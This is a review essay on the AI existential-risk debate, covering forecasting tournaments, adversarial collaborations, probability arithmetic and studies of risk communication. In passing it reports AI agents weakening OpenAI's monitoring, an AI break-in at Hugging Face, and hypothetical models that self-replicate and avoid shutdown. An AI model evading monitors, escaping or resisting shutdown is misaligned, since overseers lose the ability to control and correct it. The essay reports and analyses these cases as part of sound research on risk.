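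Even an accurate history of the idea would not show whether it is true. If a member of a doomsday cult reports an approaching asteroid, we can check with a telescope. The argument for existential risk has premises about what AI will be able to do and whether people can control it, and someone who has never heard of longtermism can examine them. Bender and Hanna's claim that the evidence is thin addresses the argument directly, and it would be just as strong an objection if the idea had come from somewhere else.

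The origin of a belief matters more when people accept it on trust, as many do. According to Ball, Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say this. If those experts picked up the idea from one another in a small community, agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements. Ball is also right that interviewers should have asked Hubinger how he arrived at his estimate.

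But the belief has spread well beyond that community. The 2023 survey found such concern common among AI researchers. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Bender and colleagues themselves complain of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions". They could answer that all these people are repeating a story that began in Silicon Valley. Even if that is so, a shared ideology cannot explain why such different people are convinced.

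Ideology matters more to the question of how much priority the risk deserves. A longtermist may rank even a tiny chance of extinction above every present injustice, because extinction would prevent trillions of possible future lives. Someone who rejects giving possible future lives that much weight has good reason to rank a tiny chance much lower. This disagreement matters less if the chance is 5 or 10 percent, because the danger to people alive now would be reason enough to act.

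Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to stop trying to build AGI and to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Anyone who fears extinction from AGI has reason to want the same.

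## Whether the risk can be estimated, and whether argument narrows the gap

How much priority to give to preventing extinction from AI depends partly on whether the chance of it is closer to one in ten or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can tell, and that governments should leave such figures out of their decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to produce better figures and to find out whether people who disagree about them can persuade one another, which they have hardly done so far.

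### Numbers without a method

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no reference class for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extending the trend in deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

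A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate what size of impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments will respond to it.

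That leaves personal judgement, which others might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections tells us little about skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises forecasters who exaggerate very rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show, under one common scoring rule, that this forecaster is the worse of the two.

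The example overstates the difficulty, because anyone who suspected this fault would look only at the rare events. A forecaster who gave 1 percent to 2,000 of them would expect about 20 to happen, but under the same assumptions only about 10 would. Nobody has 2,000 events resembling extinction from AI to check, though, so the conclusion still holds for that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of the risk are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

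### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on developing AI, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

Someone who refuses to put a number on the risk still has to judge whether it justifies action. Suppose a rule would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the rule. The rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent. A minister who rejects the rule as too harmful, but won't give a probability, is acting as if the chance were below 0.2 percent or the rule would work less well than promised.

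The essay partly answers this by arguing that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept this principle and privately put the risk at 5 percent. But the principle concerns what a government must be able to justify, and gives no reason to think the danger is small. Applied strictly, it would also delay action against any new danger until the evidence was hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it may be too late by then.

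Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities for such events, including in policy. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus at the time, and so had a stake. One of Hickman's arguments is that giving numbers makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to ask for forecasts about the next few years, but a weaker one to ask for a forecast about 2100, which nobody can score for decades.

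Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting evidence and ignorance separately. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then at least one side has a star and at most four do. The evidence therefore puts the chance of rolling a star at one sixth or more, and the three unseen sides could raise it to four sixths. Similarly, someone who gives extinction a 25 percent chance may have a lot of evidence or almost none, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe in either case. Knowing which would be useful to policymakers, though they would still have to decide how to deal with what remains unknown.

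### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the most elaborate attempt to estimate these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) summarises the results. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

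The designers knew that this was a difficult subject for a tournament. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good early indicators are hard to find. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, the organisers offered money for persuasive reasons and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this method rewards groupthink when there is little evidence, particularly in any later tournament whose participants have seen the published medians.

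| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts in the first two rows specialised in AI, while those in the last two came from all the fields. The 6 and 1 percent figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, so they are not estimates of the danger from AI alone. The AI experts' 3 percent is not far from the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But the AI experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 0.25 percent or less and another quarter giving 12 percent or more.

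In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, because events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Those people also overestimated how worried others were.

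Several participants gave more mundane explanations in comments under the institute's announcement. They said they had argued in slow comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one said he or she often waited more than a week for a reply. According to another commenter, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

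The wording of the question may also have affected the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, since experts had usually formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would matter.

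### The forecasts that have come due

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models, and to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did.

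| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was about 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it may seem, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

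That superforecasters underestimated AI progress is some evidence, but not proof, that they also underestimated the risk of extinction. If AI becomes powerful sooner than they expected, there will be more years before 2100 in which it could cause a catastrophe. But speed is only one part of the argument for concern, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about how AI will perform in a mathematics competition and still be right that people will keep control of it.

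The institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with how worried they were about each of the long-term risks. So neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody has shown any skill at estimating this risk. But the superforecasters had the worse record on AI, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses such estimates should prefer the superforecasters'.

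The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9 percent chance.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's report thought the sides had failed to agree because they had never properly engaged with each other. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the collaboration in detail, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

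Eleven sceptics took part, nine of them superforecasters, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven people on the concerned side were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and in video calls, most of them moderated. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists.

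| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them.

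Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side had put them. For instance, the concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and thought killing everyone would be very hard. If such an exercise is meant to help people understand the dispute better, this one largely succeeded.

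But these people were less likely than most to change their minds. The institute had picked them because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their view through the tournament. The result is therefore weak evidence of how someone who had never thought about the question would respond.

Opponents also seldom change each other's minds on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after adversarial collaborations on such subjects. About 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

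The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over billions of living people would not have counted. One commenter on the report objected to the focus on extinction, saying it was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. But the definition accounts for only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptical group's was 1 percent.

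The groups agreed more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at the mental work in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

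These dates reflected different ideas of what is normal. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and it is hard to think of a fact about AI that would show which one applies.

Some of the sceptics also objected to being called unconcerned. One thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

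### The search for cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the 33 most promising, they estimated how likely each event was to happen by 2030 and how it would change their view of the risk. By these estimates, the crux that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

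Many familiar talking points had little bearing on the participants' estimates of the risk. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate at all if American economic growth had averaged 4 percent a year, or if the government had required tests before companies released their models. The concerned group saw a 10 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics a 20 percent chance, but both expected this to make them slightly more worried at most. AI has since solved several famous open problems, which by the participants' own account should have done little to change their minds about extinction.

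Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would reconsider if superforecasters became more worried, and concerned participants would reconsider if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. The sceptics would not have changed their views at all in response to the alignment researchers. Following one's peers in this way could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would assume their trusted peers had learned something important, which would be a sensible reason to reconsider.

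### The arithmetic of a crux

A good crux may still move a sceptic very little, for a reason that has nothing to do with stubbornness. Suppose U is the catastrophe and C is METR's finding that models have these abilities. The law of total probability says that

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For example, one hypothetical person might put the risk at 20 percent and another at 0.1 percent.

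| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does | 32% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it does not | 16% | 0.09% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.1% |

For the concerned person, 0.25 × 32 + 0.75 × 16 = 20. For the sceptic, 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.09 comes to about 0.1.

The sceptic would take the finding seriously and raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1 percent. The concerned person's estimate would rise to 32 percent, so the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 31. If METR finds nothing, which both think more likely, the gap shrinks to about 16 points. Almost all of that change comes from the concerned person, because the sceptic expected this result and so learns very little from it.

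The formula also limits the chance a sceptic can give to a large increase in their estimate. Someone at 0.1 percent cannot consistently give more than a 1 percent chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 10 percent, because the formula's first term alone would then exceed 0.1 percent.

The real participants behaved much like this. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2 percent, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9 percent. If METR found the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.22 percent and Yael's to 30.5. If it didn't, Blake's would stay just below 0.2 and Yael's would fall to 19.4. They calculate that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. A plain weighted average of the same figures gives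 21.7.

Several surprises together could change a sceptic's estimate much more than one. To raise it from 0.1 to 20 percent, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For the invented sceptic, METR's finding is about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Two independent pieces of evidence of that strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 9 percent, and three would raise it to about 50. Real warning signs are rarely independent, though, and the participants didn't estimate what they would think after several at once. The break-in at Hugging Face and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are relevant to METR's question, but neither shows that a model can do all three things the question covers.

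### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the institute's regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause one if it was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and the chance if it had by then matched or passed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

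| AI-caused catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures depend on an assumption, so the 10 percent is not the experts' estimate of the risk. By the law of total probability, someone who gave rapid progress a one in four chance and treated everything else as slow would arrive at 4 percent by 2100. A catastrophe of this size would also leave most of humanity alive.

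The panel's forecasts suggest that the pace of AI progress explains only part of the dispute. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate was more than 160 times the sceptical group's. Most of that difference would probably remain even if the two sides agreed on how fast AI was advancing.

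The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster. The table shows the answers alongside some from the institute's previous round of questions, in April and May.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
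| Change over nine months in the expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did. By 2026 they expected faster progress on software tasks, and over the previous nine months they had raised their estimate of AI's overall impact by more than either of the other groups had. This suggests that they respond to evidence about what AI can do. It doesn't show that they now think extinction is more likely, since these questions weren't about extinction.

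They were also the group most likely to expect both a serious accident or attack and a good overall outcome. Forecasters most often imagined the harm coming from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The public's 35 percent may be consistent with polls in which a majority sees at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, even though any event that did so would also kill 50 people. People may call a risk "moderate" without thinking it probable, and Politico's question, unlike the panel's, set no date.

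## What teaching and persuasion have been shown to do

Eight weeks of argument barely changed the views of forecasters who had already made up their minds about extinction from AI. Most people have never looked into the question, and they usually become more worried when researchers show them an article, video or talk about the danger. This effect is hard to interpret because many of the studies had no control group, nearly all stopped measuring within an hour or two, and hardly any checked whether people understood the dispute better or were only more alarmed.

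### What each kind of study can show

The weakest studies ask people afterwards whether something changed their minds. Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence, and 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But people who have just read a warning can guess which answer its author wants, and they may misremember how worried they were before.

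Asking the same question before and after the reading avoids relying on people's memory of their earlier views, but answers can still change because people have second thoughts, get bored or want to be helpful. A randomised experiment controls for second thoughts and boredom by giving some participants a different text, or none, and comparing the groups. It doesn't fully control for the wish to be helpful, since only one group has read a warning. The best check for that is to ask again weeks later, which almost nobody has done.

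### Explaining the argument to AI researchers

Many efforts to spread concern about AI assume that people doubt an expert claim because they lack information, which critics call the deficit model. Wilson, for example, notes that 67 percent of the public think AI is at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than humans, while 72 percent of adults worry little or not at all about its risks. Wilson infers that people don't seem to appreciate the implications. Some may have considered them and concluded, as Steven Pinker has, that an intelligent machine need not want power.

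The best-known case against the deficit model comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after Chernobyl fallout reached their hills in 1986. Officials expected restrictions on selling the sheep to last three weeks, but on some farms they lasted years. The scientists had misjudged the local soil and ignored what the farmers knew about grazing. The farmers stopped trusting them, so more information from the same scientists would probably not have helped.

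Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers offer some support to both sides. Gates spoke to 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Gates put two claims to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people switching them off. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that the researchers were split on both claims, although 76 percent had already heard of AI safety. Some expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, and others expected testing to catch faults before release. These are predictions, so explaining the argument again would not necessarily change them. But some researchers had not known how far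 AI had progressed, and of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never arrive, nine later estimated when it might.

Five to six months later, 51 percent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the longest follow-up in any of the studies described here, and 95 percent of the researchers responded when Gates contacted them again. But there was no comparison group, and a researcher who came away convinced that the argument was weak could also have reported a lasting effect. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said they had, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their mind.

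Field tested short readings with a stronger design. The AI researchers in Field's survey rated its nine statements before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. Three of the texts were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a news article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

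Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign that the researchers held firm worldviews, but the small sample may equally explain it. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect. Some written comments do suggest reasoned disagreement. One participant objected that the text simply extended a line on a graph, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length physics allows.

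In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns also asked 28 researchers who had written machine learning papers to rate several introductions to the subject. They rated a series of blog posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt highest, and essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI tend to admire, lowest. The researchers wanted empirical evidence and writing by people in their own field, and they disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear.

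Commenters on the results pointed out that the survey had not asked whether anyone changed their mind, and that Steinhardt's posts contain very little about existential risk. A text can easily do well in such a survey by leaving out the disputed claim. One commenter thought this might be useful, because researchers who start from uncontroversial points could work out the implications themselves. Another was alarmed, since a technique for making arguments convincing works for false conclusions as well as true ones. The first replied that sceptics would be welcome to use the same approach. That seems a fair answer, provided that readers can tell what conclusion the argument is leading to.

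### Articles and videos for the public

The Existential Risk Observatory ran the first large tests on the public. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) showed each of ten groups of 50 people a news article or video. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5 percent beforehand and 20.3 percent afterwards. Videos had more effect than articles.

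Georgiadis also asked the Observatory's open question about causes of extinction before and after the article or video. Across the groups, an average of 40 percent either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. This shows very little, because anyone who has just watched a video about extinction from AI will probably think of it when asked about extinction a minute later.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second round in April 2023, which tested seven articles and videos on 350 Americans. The average estimate of the risk rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time magazine. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Articles and videos from outlets that participants trusted, such as The Economist, generally did better than those from Fox News. But each outlet had published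 something different, so either content or trust could explain the gap. A proper test of trust would show people the same article under different outlets' names.

Neither round had a control group. An informal poll by AI Impacts, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, shows why that matters. About 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh was also introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

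Across the poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. Chance could barely explain the gap between those who raised and those who lowered their estimates. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 points. The argument about music was less effective than most at raising estimates, but more effective than two of the real ones, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. People seem to have rated whether a text made sense rather than whether it gave them a reason to fear extinction, which is a reason to distrust any study that measures success by asking whether a message was "compelling".

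In an earlier round of the poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments were responsible, because estimates rose overall in later rounds without them. The sample was very small, but this is the closest any of these studies came to testing what happens when people read both sides. If the result holds up, an ordinary news article may owe much of its effect to leaving out the counterarguments.

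### A talk at Harvard and a debate in Toronto

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard University by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, before taking questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

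| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that talks of this kind are most likely to change newcomers' views, which seems right. It is less clear whether the newcomers learned something or merely deferred to a persuasive speaker. All the groups began with similar estimates. If the talk had mainly taught newcomers what the others already knew, the newcomers' estimates should have stayed close to those of the better-informed people, but they ended up higher. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, though they had heard only one speaker, for about an hour, on a question that divides specialists.

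The pattern could also be partly a product of the survey's timing, because it asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone who learned a lot from the talk may have decided that they had known only "a little" before. The survey had no control group, and the audience was far from typical, since 93 percent of those surveyed already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that, even in an anonymous survey, people may have felt some pressure to report more worry after a talk arguing for it.

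At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, which gave both sides equal time, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. The sceptics won because the winner is the side that gains votes, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The small net change could hide many people switching in both directions, and the vote didn't measure whether people changed their estimate of the risk without changing sides. But together with the AI Impacts poll, the result suggests that warnings raise concern less reliably when sceptics get to answer them.

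### Fear, and something to do about it

Research on health campaigns has found that frightening messages work better when they also give people something they can do. A smoker who is afraid of cancer and believes they can quit may try to, while one who feels helpless may stop listening. This is a problem for warnings about extinction from AI, because most readers can't do much about it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people may dismiss warnings about AI. They cite terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to their existing worldview. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, and so find forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI unrealistic. Finally, they argue that people engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience.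 If they are right, a message such as "everyone dies" should catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it.

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control, and each of the others read an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first article focused only on the danger, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

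The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. On a 7-point scale, 9 percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Most readers therefore didn't respond with denial, though they did find the article less credible. In Hoes and Gilardi's larger experiments, described earlier, headlines about extinction also made people take the danger more seriously.

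All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to its credibility and partly to its readers' greater belief that regulation would work, as the research on health campaigns would predict. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's stated intention to read or talk about the subject.

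The study's design is among the best of any covered here, but Johanna advises caution because it tested many things without firm hypotheses. It used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the writing could explain the differences. The experiment assigned articles at random but could not assign emotions, so people who felt afraid while reading may already have favoured a pause.

A test by Trippenbach and colleagues seems at first to contradict Johanna's. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

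The two results are compatible. Johanna's study shows that a warning about catastrophe can raise concern compared with no warning, while Trippenbach and colleagues' study shows that people prefer other warnings to it. In a forced choice some theme has to come last, even if every message would persuade people, and this method doesn't measure whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or contact a politician, the kinds of action the messages were meant to encourage.

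The same test gives some evidence on style. Within the themes of jobs and children, plain statements of the danger did better than emotional stories or appeals to what other people think. One of the weaker messages was a one-sentence story about a user whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. But eighteen short messages are too few to settle whether vivid stories help, and a single sentence leaves little room to tell a story.

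### Expert agreement and real incidents

Campaigners on other issues often tell people how many scientists agree. *The Gateway Belief Model* explains the theory that people who learn that scientific agreement is stronger than they had thought will adjust their own views, and then become more willing to support public action. An experiment with 6,301 Americans supported this sequence. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists indirectly increased support for AI research by changing how much agreement people perceived. Because these messages promoted socially beneficial AI, the experiments provide little evidence of how people would respond to a warning.

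Citing expert consensus is poorly suited to extinction risk because experts disagree about it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found widespread concern but no agreement that extinction will happen. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion ranked last of eleven at raising people's estimates of the risk. A commenter pointed out a likely reason, which is that participants read that experts put the risk at around 5 percent, when the median participant had started at 11 percent.

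The argument that looked like the greatest failure may therefore have been one of the most informative. Someone who puts the risk at 11 percent, learns that the typical researcher says 5 percent, and lowers their estimate a little has responded sensibly to the evidence. A campaigner could avoid lowering people's estimates by quoting only Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but the audience would then have a less accurate idea of what experts think.

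People also care who is speaking. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested scripts on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophic risk seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

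For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. What had sounded like conjecture now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals. Similarly, some of the AI researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 who had no interest in alignment research said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

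The incident was probably not the only cause of the change between rounds. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one about dehumanisation. Engagious does not say how many people took part or give any figures for the effect. A striking incident can also mislead people who hear that an AI "escaped" but not that its usual safeguards were missing, a point Mitchell made.

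### Arguing with a chatbot

People can raise their own objections in a conversation, whereas a writer has to guess them. *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports experiments in which people talked with an AI chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations averaged less than eight and a half minutes, and more than a quarter of participants were uncertain about the theory afterwards.

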